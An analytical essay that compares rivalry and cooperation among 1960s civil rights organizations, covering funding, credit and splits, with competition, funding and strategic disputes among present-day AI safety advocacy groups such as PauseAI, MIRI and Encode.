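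The Voter Education Project began in the spring of 1962 and registered about 600,000 people in just over two years. Its director complained that some NAACP branches took credit for other groups' work, and the branches accused their rivals of the same. Even so, it is the period's best example of a division of labor that a funder helped to arrange. The NAACP's branches reached more communities than any newcomer could, while competition sent organizers into places the NAACP considered hopeless. If Wilkins was right about Mississippi, work in those places meant fewer registrations elsewhere.

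The groups had no such arrangement in Albany, Georgia. In November 1961, two SNCC workers helped found a coalition there to desegregate the whole city. NAACP officials objected that Albany already had an NAACP branch, although it was almost inactive, and one official advised a youth leader to stay away from anything SNCC started. In December the coalition's president invited King, whose arrival drew crowds and the press. SNCC's workers resented that he became the figurehead of a campaign they had begun. Police arrested King along with more than 250 marchers. The coalition then accepted a vague truce to get them out of jail, and the city soon ignored it.

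Ryan writes that infighting and poor planning in Albany almost destroyed the movement. The sociologist Aldon Morris calls the campaign crucial because it showed that organizers could mobilize a Black community on a large scale and taught them what to avoid. Both can be right. Rivalry explains only part of the failure, since the police chief, Laurie Pritchett, had studied nonviolent tactics and arranged to send prisoners to jails in other counties, and would have been a difficult opponent even for a united campaign. Rivalry did its clearest damage in the negotiations, where local leaders, SNCC and the SCLC had no agreed way to decide what to demand or when to stop.

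### The leadership council and its pooled fund

By the spring of 1963 the NAACP and the SCLC were openly at odds over fundraising and recruitment. In June an assassin killed Medgar Evers, and Currier feared that the crisis in Mississippi would divide the two organizations further. He thought he could at least do something about the money. Eight days after he and the leaders settled on a plan, 96 bankers, executives and foundation officials came to breakfast at the Carlyle Hotel in New York and heard the heads of the civil rights organizations speak in turn.

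Currier hoped to raise $1.5 million. Abrahamson puts the pledges that morning at more than $800,000, while the historian Nancy Weiss puts them at $500,000. By mid-July, according to the *New York Times*, the new Council for United Civil Rights Leadership had allocated $565,000. Its members were the five organizations in the table, plus the Legal Defense Fund and the National Council of Negro Women. Kirk writes in *Montgomery Bus Boycott, 1955–1956* that Currier proposed the council to avoid squabbles over funds.

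Tax law split the money into two pools before the members could bargain over shares. Most of the organizations were not charities under the tax code, so gifts to them were not deductible. The council distributed gifts from donors who did not need a deduction. A second body, the Committee for Welfare, Education and Legal Defense, received money from foundations and from donors who wanted a deduction. An organization with a charitable arm could therefore draw on money that others could not.

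The rule for dividing the rest mattered more to some members than to others. Seven equal shares of $565,000 would have been about $81,000 each, which was 7 percent of the NAACP's national budget of $1.2 million but 16 times the $5,000 grant that *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement* describes as an important addition to SNCC's income in 1961. Equal shares would have helped the newest groups catch up with the oldest, whereas shares proportional to existing budgets would have kept the groups in the same order of size.

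Even the larger groups gained from the joint appeal. Jack Greenberg, who had succeeded Marshall at the Legal Defense Fund, said the leaders would otherwise have had no access to the donors at the breakfast. The council also gave the leaders a regular place to talk. They met on the day of Kennedy's funeral to discuss what his death meant for their strategy.

Friction grew in the spring of 1964, as SNCC and CORE prepared to bring hundreds of Northern students to Mississippi for Freedom Summer. Currier, who found he could not influence important decisions, resigned in September. James Forman, SNCC's executive secretary, thought Currier should leave because he was white and did not belong to the movement. But he also wrote that Currier had probably done the most to hold the group together, because Currier represented a source of funds. The council reduced one kind of quarrel for about a year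 but could not settle disagreements over strategy.

### The March on Washington

Malcolm X gave a harsher account of the council in a November 1963 speech, accusing the Kennedys and Currier of using its money to take over the March on Washington that August and make it harmless. Abrahamson replies that the speech got several important facts wrong. At a White House meeting in June, the civil rights leaders unanimously rejected Kennedy's request for a truce in the demonstrations, and Currier spoke in favor of the march. Abrahamson kept control of his history's conclusions, but the Taconic Foundation commissioned it, so it does not settle the question of Currier's motives.

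The march had grown less confrontational. A. Philip Randolph, the union leader who proposed it, had threatened a similar march in 1941 over jobs in the defense industry. In 1963 the larger organizations wanted a peaceful rally for Kennedy's civil rights bill. In *March on Washington* (1963), a memo to the NAACP's branches, Wilkins said he had joined after several weeks of discussion and expected the event to give the bill a tremendous push.

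Wilkins objected to Bayard Rustin as the march's director, partly because opponents could use Rustin's past against the movement, so Randolph became director himself and made Rustin his deputy. On the day of the march, other leaders persuaded John Lewis, SNCC's chairman, to soften a speech that attacked the bill as inadequate. Historians still disagree about whether the compromises broadened the march or only made it blander. The rivals gave up a more critical speech and any plans for civil disobedience, and in return could show Congress a crowd of about 250,000 with one main demand.

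They also kept doing different jobs. Joseph Rauh, a lawyer who lobbied alongside Wilkins, recalled in an account published by the Clarence Mitchell Papers that Wilkins called a meeting for July 2 and invited some 50 allied organizations and about 50 religious and other groups. Rauh later said that King's protests changed public opinion and that Wilkins knew how to turn that change into laws. Rauh was Wilkins's ally, but the Civil Rights Act of 1964 fits his description well.

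Younger activists were less impressed with the NAACP. Time's *The Awful Roar* reported in 1963 that it had become fashionable among militants to call the organization old-fashioned. Roy Wilkins, who led the NAACP, answered that he welcomed the pressure but many of the militants did not know the history of the fight against segregation.

### Selma and the break over Black Power

SNCC had organized in Selma, Alabama, for nearly two years when the SCLC arrived in January 1965 to campaign for a voting rights law. SNCC's workers wanted to build lasting local leadership, and they expected King to bring reporters and then leave. SNCC declined to sponsor the march of March 7, although Lewis joined it as an individual. State troopers beat him and many other marchers near the Edmund Pettus Bridge in front of television cameras. Two days later King led a second march to the bridge and turned it around.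 He had reached an understanding with federal officials that most marchers knew nothing about, and many in SNCC never trusted him again.

President Johnson sent a voting rights bill to Congress within days and signed it in August. SNCC had prepared the ground in Selma and the SCLC could attract the national press, so the movement benefited from both organizations even though they got along badly. Their poor relations hurt their later cooperation. In Mississippi, the joint council of civil rights groups was also breaking up. The Harvard Crimson's *Civil Rights Groups Organize Separate Projects* reported in April 1965 that several members were dissatisfied with the council and that the major groups were planning their own projects.

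The organizations split openly in June 1966, after a gunman wounded James Meredith on his one-man march through Mississippi and they resumed it. Wilkins and Whitney Young of the Urban League withdrew after arguing with Stokely Carmichael, SNCC's new chairman, over the march's criticism of the administration and the use of an armed group as guards. In Greenwood, Carmichael led the crowd in calling for "Black Power." Wilkins condemned the slogan at the NAACP's convention in July, while CORE endorsed it. King disliked the phrase but would not denounce the people who used it.

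The dispute concerned goals and allies as well as wording. SNCC and CORE were giving up on integration as the goal and on white liberals as partners, while the NAACP and the Urban League depended on both. SNCC voted to exclude its remaining white staff in December 1966, and in 1967 CORE dropped "multiracial" from the description of its membership. The break brought new ideas about Black political and economic independence, which many local groups took up, but it ended the cooperation that had allowed protesters, lawyers and lobbyists to work on the same law.

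### Where the money went

Haines argued in a 1984 article and a 1988 book that this militancy had helped moderates financially. He collected figures on the outside income of seven organizations, including gifts from individuals, churches, unions, foundations and companies. He ranked the organizations from most to least moderate: the Urban League, the NAACP, the Legal Defense Fund, the Southern Regional Council, the SCLC, CORE and SNCC.

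Morgan (1990) summarizes Haines's results in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*. The moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957, the movement's total rose sharply in the 1960s, and the income of SNCC and CORE fell after 1965. Haines concluded that the appearance of radical alternatives had moved white donors to support the moderates. If donors had reacted to militancy by abandoning the whole cause, the moderates should have lost money too.

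The organizations' own figures from the time show a similar pattern. The earlier figures come from the NAACP's archives. Those for 1965 and 1966 come from *Militant Negro Groups Lose Jewish Support; Charged with Anti-Semitism*, the news agency JTA's account of a *New York Times* survey.

| Organization | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Legal Defense Fund | $361,000 (1959) | Over $586,000 (1961) |
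| SCLC | $1.5 million (1965) | Under $1 million (1966) |
| SNCC (New York office's estimate) | Usual level for the season | 40 to 45 percent lower (1966) |
| CORE | No figure given | "Significantly" lower (1966) |
| NAACP | No figure given | "A new peak" (1966) |
| Scholarship, Education and Defense Fund for Racial Equality | $175,000 (fiscal 1965) | $231,000 (first 10 months of fiscal 1966) |

A serious weakness in Haines's data, which he acknowledged, is that 46 percent of the outside income is estimated or missing. The resulting errors are unlikely to have created a dramatic rise over a decade, but they could easily shift a turning point by a year or two. That matters because his argument depends on whether the moderates' money rose after the radicals became prominent.

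News events could explain much of the growth in donations before 1965. Currier's breakfast took place weeks after the police violence in Birmingham and days after Evers's murder, and it raised money for SNCC as well as the Urban League. If donors were responding to segregationist brutality, every organization should have gained, and until 1965 radicals and moderates mostly did. If donors had instead been choosing moderates over radicals, the gap in donations between the two would have widened.

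The early figures also show that protest did not help all moderates equally. The Legal Defense Fund's income rose by 62 percent in the two years that included the sit-ins and the Freedom Rides, while the NAACP began running a deficit. The two had similar goals, so the difference is hard to explain by how reasonable each looked next to CORE. The Fund was defending students in court, which gave donors a specific reason to pay for lawyers, and it also benefited from the old confusion over the two organizations' similar names.

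The gap that Haines's argument requires did appear after 1965, but some of the moderates' gain may have been money that donors moved from radicals. Joseph Willen, who ran a large Jewish charity federation in New York, told the *Times* that he had "switched" his support to the Urban League and to the Scholarship, Education and Defense Fund for Racial Equality, a tax-deductible fund with links to CORE that paid for scholarships, voter registration and legal help. Haines found that total giving grew, which suggests that diversion does not explain all of the gain, but this does not show how much of each group's gain was new money.

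The fall in contributions is also hard to attribute to Black Power alone. A CORE official traced his organization's losses to February 1966, when a local CORE leader in Mount Vernon, New York, said that Hitler had not killed enough Jews. That was four months before Carmichael's speech in Greenwood. The SCLC never adopted the "Black Power" slogan but still lost at least a third of its income.

The movement's legal victories and its move to the North may have mattered as much. Congress had passed the main laws against Southern segregation by August 1965, and the organizations were turning to housing, jobs and schools in Northern cities. Alan Gartner, a former CORE official, said that some white supporters who had been generous about helping Black people in the South were less generous closer to home. The riots that began spreading through those cities probably frightened some donors and prompted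 others to fund moderate alternatives, as Jenkins and Eckert's findings on foundations suggest. Haines could count the funding of moderates as a radical flank effect, but the rioters did not belong to SNCC or CORE.

Haines also pointed to the laws of 1964 and 1965 as concessions that officials made to moderates during a racial crisis. But the Watts riot in Los Angeles broke out five days after Johnson signed the Voting Rights Act, so the riot cannot have helped pass it. The nonviolent confrontations in Birmingham and Selma, both led by King's organization, came before the Act.

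His figures are therefore good evidence that militancy did not ruin the moderates' finances, but weaker evidence that it caused the increase. The loss of income clearly damaged the radicals. In his history of the movement, Doug McAdam links its decline to shrinking outside support and the collapse of agreement on goals and tactics. August Meier and Elliott Rudwick's history of CORE describes an organization with heavy debts and many inactive chapters by the late 1960s. SNCC had hardly any staff left by 1970. Both organizations had also lost members over their new direction, so even full funding might not have saved them.

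### The NAACP and its former legal arm

The NAACP created the Legal Defense Fund in 1940. A few years after the two separated, the sit-ins made them competitors. Arrested students needed lawyers immediately, and the Fund often represented them without going through the local NAACP branch. The NAACP was also spending $75,000 to $100,000 a year on its own legal work. Thurgood Marshall, who led the Fund, and Robert Carter, the NAACP's chief lawyer, were on bad terms.

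In 1962 a committee tried to divide the work. The Fund would handle desegregation cases, and the NAACP's lawyers would handle legislation, attacks on the NAACP itself and disputes within its branches. Wilkins then sent the branches a memo telling them to refer any case that went beyond the "routine," but he barely explained what that meant. The agreement became harder to keep as protests multiplied.

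This history weakens Zald and McCarthy's use of the dispute as an example of scarcity. The two organizations were already quarreling over donations in 1961, when the Fund's income was growing quickly. Unequal growth was enough to cause resentment, because the NAACP believed its reputation was bringing in the Fund's donations. Scarcity may still explain why the NAACP stopped tolerating the shared name in the late 1970s.

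In 1982 the NAACP sued to make the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund stop using the NAACP's initials. It won in the trial court the next year, but a federal appeals court reversed the decision in 1985 because the NAACP had waited too long to object. The Fund kept the name, so donors could still confuse the two organizations, both of which had built their reputations on civil rights litigation.

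## What AI safety organizations compete for

The organizations that campaign about the dangers of advanced AI are far younger and smaller than the NAACP, but they also depend on a few donors, court the same reporters and legislators, and have names that outsiders confuse. Most of them fear *superintelligence*, AI that would outperform people at nearly every mental task, because nobody yet knows how to keep such a system under human control. They disagree about what governments should do. *Pause advocates* mainly demand that development of the most advanced AI be halted or banned. *Governance-focused organizations* mainly research, draft and lobby for rules short of a halt, such as transparency, testing and liability.

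### The groups and their demands

| Group | Main demand | Main tactics | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A treaty to pause the most advanced general AI until developers can prove it safe and keep it under democratic control | Lawful protests, local groups, emails to politicians | Public and politicians in over 15 countries |
| PauseAI US | A similar treaty | Lawful protests, lobbying | American public, Congress |
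| Stop AI | A permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can | Blockades, disrupted talks, a hunger strike | AI companies, the press |
| ControlAI | A ban on developing superintelligence | Briefings, advertising | Legislators |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | An international agreement to halt work toward superintelligence | Books, research, a draft treaty | Policymakers, general readers |
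| Encode | State and federal AI safety laws | Drafting bills, lobbying | Legislators |
| Center for AI Safety | Treating extinction from AI as a global priority | Research, public statements, a separate lobbying fund | Researchers, officials |
| Future of Life Institute | A six-month pause (2023), then a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it (2025) | Open letters, grants, lobbying | Public, officials, other groups |

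The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Stop AI began a year later as an offshoot. *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, published in the AI newsletter Transformer in November 2025, cites PauseAI's explanation that its leaders had refused to let Stop AI's founders carry out illegal protests.

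MIRI and ControlAI want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, so by their demands they belong with PauseAI. By their methods they are closer to Encode. ControlAI organizes no demonstrations, and Transformer considers its most notable achievement a statement on AI's extinction risk that members of both houses of the British Parliament signed. (It also once hired a blimp to fly over an AI summit.)

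The Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute don't fit either class. The Center does research and runs a lobbying fund for ordinary legislation, but its best-known public statement, a sentence on extinction risk from May 2023, doesn't call for a halt or any particular rule. The Institute's 2023 open letter inspired PauseAI's demand. The Institute also lobbies for regulation and funds other groups, including some of its potential rivals.

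### Who pays for the field

Pause advocates have very little money. In mid-2026, da Rui and Fournes, two of PauseAI's staff, wrote in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that the organization had operated on less than $600,000 since 2023 and would run out of money in October 2026. They said it needed $300,000 a year to survive, about $1 million to grow as planned, and $3.5 million to run paid campaigns and hire staff in several regions. PauseAI US is about as small. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, its director, Elmore, reported a staff of three and a projected annual budget of $440,000, and hoped to raise $1 million in 2026.

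The field as a whole is not poor. The table lists funding estimates from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, and each funder's main link to AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The Bulletin warns that its numbers are often best guesses and may include some money twice.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Link to AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400 million | $1 billion | Its main donor Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic |
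| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Advises many different donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Its donor Jaan Tallinn invested in Anthropic and DeepMind |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Invested in Anthropic under an earlier name |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric Schmidt, once Google's chief executive, invested in Anthropic |
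| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million | Owns a large stake in OpenAI |

Four of these links date from May 2021, when Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round and Moskovitz, Schmidt and the organization now called Macroscopic joined it. Funders with a link to an AI company account for 89 percent of the 2025 total in the table and 80 percent of the total expected for 2026. Most of this money does not come from the companies, since Moskovitz and Tallinn made their first fortunes at Facebook and Skype. Direct gifts from the companies have been much smaller. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists together put just over $10 million into a joint fund for safety research.

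Money from AI companies and their employees may soon matter more. The OpenAI Foundation expects to become one of the larger funders, and its AI program covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and the effects of AI on young people. Employees of the AI companies also hold shares they may give away. A fundraising writer, whose summary appeared alongside Manifund's 2025 grants announcement, thinks $37 billion or more from Anthropic and OpenAI "could be in play" in a single year, across all causes. The writer advises charities to impress the evaluators those employees already trust, which is awkward for groups that tell the same employees to quit.

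Elmore believes that Coefficient turned PauseAI down because it serves Anthropic's interests. The figures show that some donors have such a conflict, but a funder could also refuse because it doubts that protests work. Tallinn's giving is evidence against the simplest version of the accusation. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he finances, recommended $1.6 million for MIRI, an organization that wants to end the business Anthropic is in.

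### Whether one fund excluded advocacy

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's published recommendations for 2025 include grants for advocacy, contrary to a 2026 claim by a commenter on an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. The commenter said the fund had given PauseAI nothing because it had blocked all funding for advocacy. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists about $1.6 million for the AI Policy Institute, which conducts polls and presses for regulation. It also lists $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying fund, $516,000 for Encode and $383,000 for the Secure AI Project, which helps draft state laws. These four grants came to $3.3 million, about a tenth of the round.

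The 2026 rules don't mention an exclusion either. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) tells applicants that it does not target a specific type of organization. Two of its special rounds that year, on climate change and animal welfare, explicitly invite advocacy. The Bulletin lists liability laws, "speed limits" and off-switches for AI among Tallinn's own priorities.

The fund may have favored groups that lobby over groups that protest. The 2025 list, which covers most of the recommendations, does not include PauseAI, PauseAI US, Stop AI or ControlAI. In 2024 PauseAI US received several of the fund's small advance grants but nothing in the main round, which left it fully funded only until the end of that year. The fund could also have adopted an unwritten policy since then.

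Funding depends heavily on who evaluates the applications. Twelve evaluators in three panels scored the 2025 applicants, and Tallinn decided how much weight to give each evaluator. Nearly all of the money for Encode and MIRI came from a panel of three people chosen to consider freedom. The main panel of six, which included two of MIRI's leaders, recommended only $46,000 for MIRI. The field is so small that the people qualified to judge an application often run one of the applicant's rivals or partners.

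The fund also made about 28 percent of its recommendations as matching pledges, which pay out only if a group raises money elsewhere. Most of MIRI's grant took this form. These pledges can make groups less dependent on one donor, but they also lead dozens of organizations to ask the same outside donors for money at about the same time.

Lobbying groups also lack secure funding. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress, warned in 2025 that it might have to close for lack of money. Press coverage that traced the funding of Washington policy groups to a few rich donors may have made other donors wary. Individual donors can keep a small group going, and some support more than one. In late 2024, one donor gave PauseAI US a bitcoin, then worth about $90,000, and planned to give PauseAI a similar amount.

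Da Rui and Fournes of PauseAI say that one way their organization could do harm is by raising money that would otherwise go to better uses. They propose to monitor whether its donations come from the same pool that funds other valuable work, but admit that the effect is hard to observe. Economists who looked for diverted donations among charities also found it hard to observe.

### PauseAI's map of roles

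Da Rui and Fournes argue that AI safety groups "reinforce one another rather than compete." They borrow a framework from the activist Bill Moyer, who believed that a lasting movement needs people in four roles and stalls when one role is missing or crowds out the others.

| Role | What it does | Who fills it, according to PauseAI |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen | Understands the problem and treats concern as normal | The public, science communicators, experts such as Geoffrey Hinton |
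| Change Agent | Organizes citizens into a lasting constituency | PauseAI |
| Reformer | Briefs politicians and drafts policy | ControlAI, MIRI |
| Rebel | Forces the issue onto the agenda through defiance | Groups driven by general anti-AI feeling |

The argument for this division of labor is that politicians already hear good proposals but have no reason to act on them. At PauseAI's Brussels conference in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support. PauseAI therefore offers to mobilize voters, while policy organizations draft a treaty and help persuade elites. If this argument is right, policy groups benefit from PauseAI's growth even when they want something milder than a pause.

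Da Rui and Fournes use Tilly's account of worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment to explain how voters impress politicians. They expect mass emails to show numbers, a consistent message and commitment, and experienced volunteers to show worthiness in meetings. PauseAI's numbers are still small. About 300 people joined its London march in February 2026, which PauseAI calls the largest AI safety protest so far. That is fewer than the number Wouters and Walgrave used to represent a *small* protest in their experiment with Belgian politicians.

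The emails may also show less commitment than PauseAI hopes. Da Rui and Fournes write that a message counts because the sender took time out of a busy life, but their software lets supporters send a personalized one in under a minute. An official who knows this will discount the message. PauseAI's supporters may not be united, either. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on their essay, estimated that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than about other harms from AI. PauseAI responds by letting people join for different reasons while keeping one demand, much as the pure food coalition did.

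Other groups accept this map of roles only in part. Elmore's organization accepts that roles can be complementary, having long argued that its blunt demands make more cautious lobbyists' requests seem reasonable. But ControlAI also advertises to win over the public, which PauseAI considers part of its own job. ControlAI also harshly criticizes Coefficient, the policy groups' largest funder, and devotes over 500 words of its strategy to it. In *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, a PauseAI organizer says goodbye to the effective altruism movement, which supplied many of the field's early staff and donors, and offers cooperation only "on PauseAI terms."

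PauseAI doesn't keep strictly to its own role either. Its German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, and it would hire a policy director if it had a budget of $1 million. It also refuses to ally with anyone it expects to foster violence or use tactics that undermine its long-term aims. This excludes many potential Rebels, although Moyer considered that role essential. The other organizations in the scheme have not agreed to its division of roles.

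### Attention and names

Transformer's guide shows how hard it is for a small group to control its image. PauseAI's supporters objected to the label "anti-AI," pointing out that many of them like technology and oppose only one kind of AI. Transformer updated the article to clarify that the groups do not all oppose every form of AI. The field's donors also help pay for some of the journalism that explains the field to outsiders. Transformer disclosed that Coefficient is its main funder and that the Future of Life Institute supports its publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $783,000 for Tarbell in 2025.

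National news organizations may overlook the advocacy groups in favor of famous individuals. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for National Public Radio, presents the debate as a range of competing voices. Its illustration shows six people, including Hinton, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the political strategist Steve Bannon. None of the six runs a group in the first table.

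Similar names cause trouble between groups, as they did for the NAACP and its former legal arm. Elmore complains that Stop AI's founders "basically" stole PauseAI's name after she removed them. In the same discussion, someone had to apologize for blaming PauseAI for disrupting a talk that Stop AI had disrupted. After OpenAI reportedly locked down its offices in November 2025 over alleged threats from a person linked to Stop AI, PauseAI US had to announce that the two groups did not work together. Stop AI denounced the person and said it had warned the authorities. PauseAI has had the same problem with PauseAI US, whose leaders it publicly disowned in 2026. One forum user admitted disliking PauseAI for about a year because of what PauseAI US did.

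In 2023 a critic on another online forum also complained that the Center for AI Safety had taken the name of a whole field that others had built. The critic argued that outsiders looking for help would go to the Center first, that its website was already the top search result for "AI safety," and that any mistake it made would then damage everyone's reputation. Another user replied that "center" means little more than "institute," and that the Center's statement on extinction risk, which leading scientists and company heads had signed, made it easier for other groups to be heard. The critic agreed that the statement had added more to the field's credibility than the name had taken away.

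The two were arguing about whether one organization can gain reputation only at another's expense. The statement suggests otherwise, because officials who took the Center seriously became more willing to listen to other groups. The top search result is different, since only one website can have it.

### Credit for promises, laws and elections

PauseAI's list of achievements contains both firm and weak claims of credit. Its British chapter wrote an open letter, signed by 60 policymakers, to Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis about the company's safety commitments. Da Rui and Fournes add that the British government's AI testing institute had not received Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release, but did receive Gemini 3 Pro a couple of months after the letter. Anyone can check the signatures, but the order of events does not show that the letter changed Google's behavior, and Da Rui and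 Fournes do not claim that it did. They make a stronger claim about their Brussels conference, which they say "led" Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's negotiators on the EU AI Act, to suggest conditional limits on AI development.

ControlAI and PauseAI have both collected signatures from British politicians. If a politician signs both groups' texts, each group can report a success, but a funder can't tell whether the second signature added anything.

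Credit for American laws is even harder to divide. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have blocked state AI laws for years. With that margin, no organization can show that its lobbying decided the vote. The dispute had been much closer a day earlier, when Senator Marsha Blackburn withdrew from a compromise that would have kept a weaker version. Whoever influenced her would therefore have the best claim to credit, but AI safety groups, state attorneys general, governors, child safety groups and musicians' representatives had all been pushing against the provision.

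Encode and the Secure AI Project have a better-documented claim to credit for California's 2025 AI transparency law, since they officially sponsored the bill along with Economic Security California Action. Sponsorship is good evidence that a group worked on the bill, but not that the bill would have failed without that group. Anthropic also endorsed the bill before it passed. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's, so the California bill's sponsors may deserve some credit for New York's law too.

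Election results are the easiest successes for a group to claim credit for, but the hardest to interpret as evidence of its influence. A group that endorses ten candidates who each have a 90 percent chance of winning can expect nine victories, even if its support changes nothing. Funders judging such claims about the November 2026 congressional elections can learn more from close races and from whether the winners sponsor the bills their backers wanted.

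## Disputes between AI pause advocates and governance-focused groups

Pause advocates and governance-focused groups disagree about whether milder laws and good relations with AI companies make a disaster less likely or help the companies bring it about.

### The case against partial measures

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), posted under the name So8res, MIRI president Nate Soares writes that the people who run AI companies often admit that superintelligence could well wipe out the human race. In his view, they justify building it anyway by saying that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. Soares isn't sure what someone in that position ought to do. But he thinks that anyone who chooses to build superintelligence also has a greater duty to "change the circumstances," and that Anthropic's leaders are not living up to that duty.

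Pause advocates apply similar reasoning to legislation. A company that obeys a transparency law looks responsible, and legislators who have passed one AI bill may feel they have dealt with the problem, while the dangerous work goes on. One critic of Anthropic argues that founding a "safety-first" competitor sped up the race so much that nothing the company did later could make up for it. (The critic concedes that this is not a balanced analysis.)

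Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has called people "deluded" for thinking they can influence AI companies from within. Company ties can distort judgment even without bribery, because someone whose salary, friends or next grant comes from an AI company has a reason to find its behavior acceptable. A commenter on an effective altruism forum expects donations from Anthropic's staff to fund technical researchers who "will not rock the boat" rather than campaigns to stop AI development in the United States and China.

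### The case for rules and access

Catastrophe is not certain even if nobody slows AI down, so governance-focused groups can reply that anything that makes it less likely is worth doing now. California already has a transparency law, while a treaty to halt AI may never be adopted. In a forum debate about PauseAI, one commenter said that many people in AI safety would like governments to slow AI down but, unlike PauseAI, don't want the more responsible companies to stop on their own.

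Some safety work also needs the companies' cooperation. Outsiders can't test an unreleased model unless its developer lets them. Pause advocates benefit from this work too, because a finding by a company's own researchers is hard for politicians to dismiss.

Credibility with officials is another reason for caution. PauseAI's chief executive, Fournes, says prominent figures such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio keep their distance from the group to protect a middle position.

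Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the fullest recent defense of working at the frontier in an October 2026 reply to a critic, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces. Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top" in which a company that builds AI responsibly can "raise the bar for the entire industry." He says this works far better if the company is at the frontier. Pause advocates object to that condition because it gives the company a reason to keep up in a race it considers dangerous. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the argument. A policy group can support achievable laws without accepting his argument.

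### How likely a halt is

Much of the disagreement depends on how likely a halt is. Suppose that modest rules would lower the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points and a halt would lower it by 15. If a campaign for the rules has a 50 percent chance of success, it lowers the risk by 1 point on average. A campaign for a halt needs only about a 7 percent chance of success to do as well.

Even if the rules provide cover, passing them does harm overall only if it reduces the chance of a later halt by more than about 13 percentage points, since a halt would provide 15 points of protection and the rules provide about 2. If a halt had only a 10 percent chance without the rules, they would still do more good than harm even if they made a halt impossible. But if it had a 40 percent chance and the rules cut that to 20 percent, they would remove 3 points of expected protection and add only 2.

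The charge is therefore most convincing to people who think a halt is realistic. Rules might also make a halt more likely, for example by forcing companies to report incidents that alarm the public. Both sides are guessing about the size of these effects, which helps explain why neither persuades the other.

### Criticism of people who join AI companies

In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, a researcher formerly at the funder Coefficient Giving, announced that he was joining Anthropic. He wrote that the technology such companies were building had a significant probability of "destroying the entire future of the human species." Elmore publicly responded "Sellout" and called his explanation "grade A cope," meaning that he was deceiving himself. A writer who interviewed her soon afterward had felt some sympathy for Carlsmith, but wondered after reading her post whether that was too forgiving.

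Elmore made much the same complaint about the effective altruism movement as a whole. In a farewell post on its forum, she wrote that its members should be ashamed of their complicity and that she would work only for outside control of AI. One reader, who had given PauseAI $30,000 partly because of her earlier posts, replied, "I don't think writing off people like me is a good idea."

Another reply cited a survey of the forum's users in which 13 percent wanted nobody ever to build artificial general intelligence, 26 percent wanted some kind of pause immediately, and 21 percent wanted one if a particular event happened or a threshold was reached. Only 5 percent wanted to speed up AI development in a safe American laboratory. Someone answered that these figures did not address Elmore's main criticism, which was of people who believe the companies may kill everyone but stay friendly with them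 or accept their salaries.

Many people who favor a pause keep away from the organizations that demand one. One forum user explained that any such organization has to choose a strategy and a message, and each choice will put off some people who like the general idea. Protest chants are an example. After watching a video of demonstrators calling Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis "reckless," one critic considered the protest "juvenile and unserious." The critic also accused protesters of calling company heads evil, but withdrew that claim when someone pointed out that the video did not support it.

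Conviction explains Elmore's criticism better than money does. She says that campaigning for a pause made her quit her job and eventually give up "all the comforts of a community I loved," and her farewell post offended people who were already donating. According to a critic's summary, she has also argued that calling people out brings in donations and recruits, so she may have expected her criticism to gain some supporters. But she later returned to the same forum to ask for donations, and wrote that PauseAI and effective altruism still had much in common. She had not found enough donors elsewhere to do without the ones there.

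### Stop AI's departure

Stop AI's founders left PauseAI in 2024 in a dispute over illegal protests. The immediate cause was a disagreement about conduct, although the founders may also have believed that lawful protest would fail. Money is an unlikely explanation because PauseAI had very little. The complaint about Stop AI's similar name concerned reputation and arose only after the split.

Stop AI later reportedly removed its founders. A group that breaks the law on purpose has to keep deciding how far its members may go, a question PauseAI mostly avoids by staying within the law. That could make disputes over conduct more common in Stop AI, but it does not establish why the founders were removed.

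Outsiders still associate PauseAI with Stop AI. In April, after an attack on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Fortune (2026) ran an article on the two as "anti-AI groups" facing questions. PauseAI had parted from Stop AI's founders two years earlier over tactics much milder than the attack. In *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, PauseAI calls the attacks on Altman and his home morally wrong and contrary to its aims.

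### The break between PauseAI and PauseAI US

The sharpest break was between two pause groups, PauseAI and PauseAI US. PauseAI used to describe PauseAI US as one of the national organizations in its network, each running its own campaigns. By mid-2026, da Rui and Fournes were introducing PauseAI's appeal for support by noting that PauseAI US was a separate entity with a different approach. Around the start of September, Fournes emailed supporters that PauseAI "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership."

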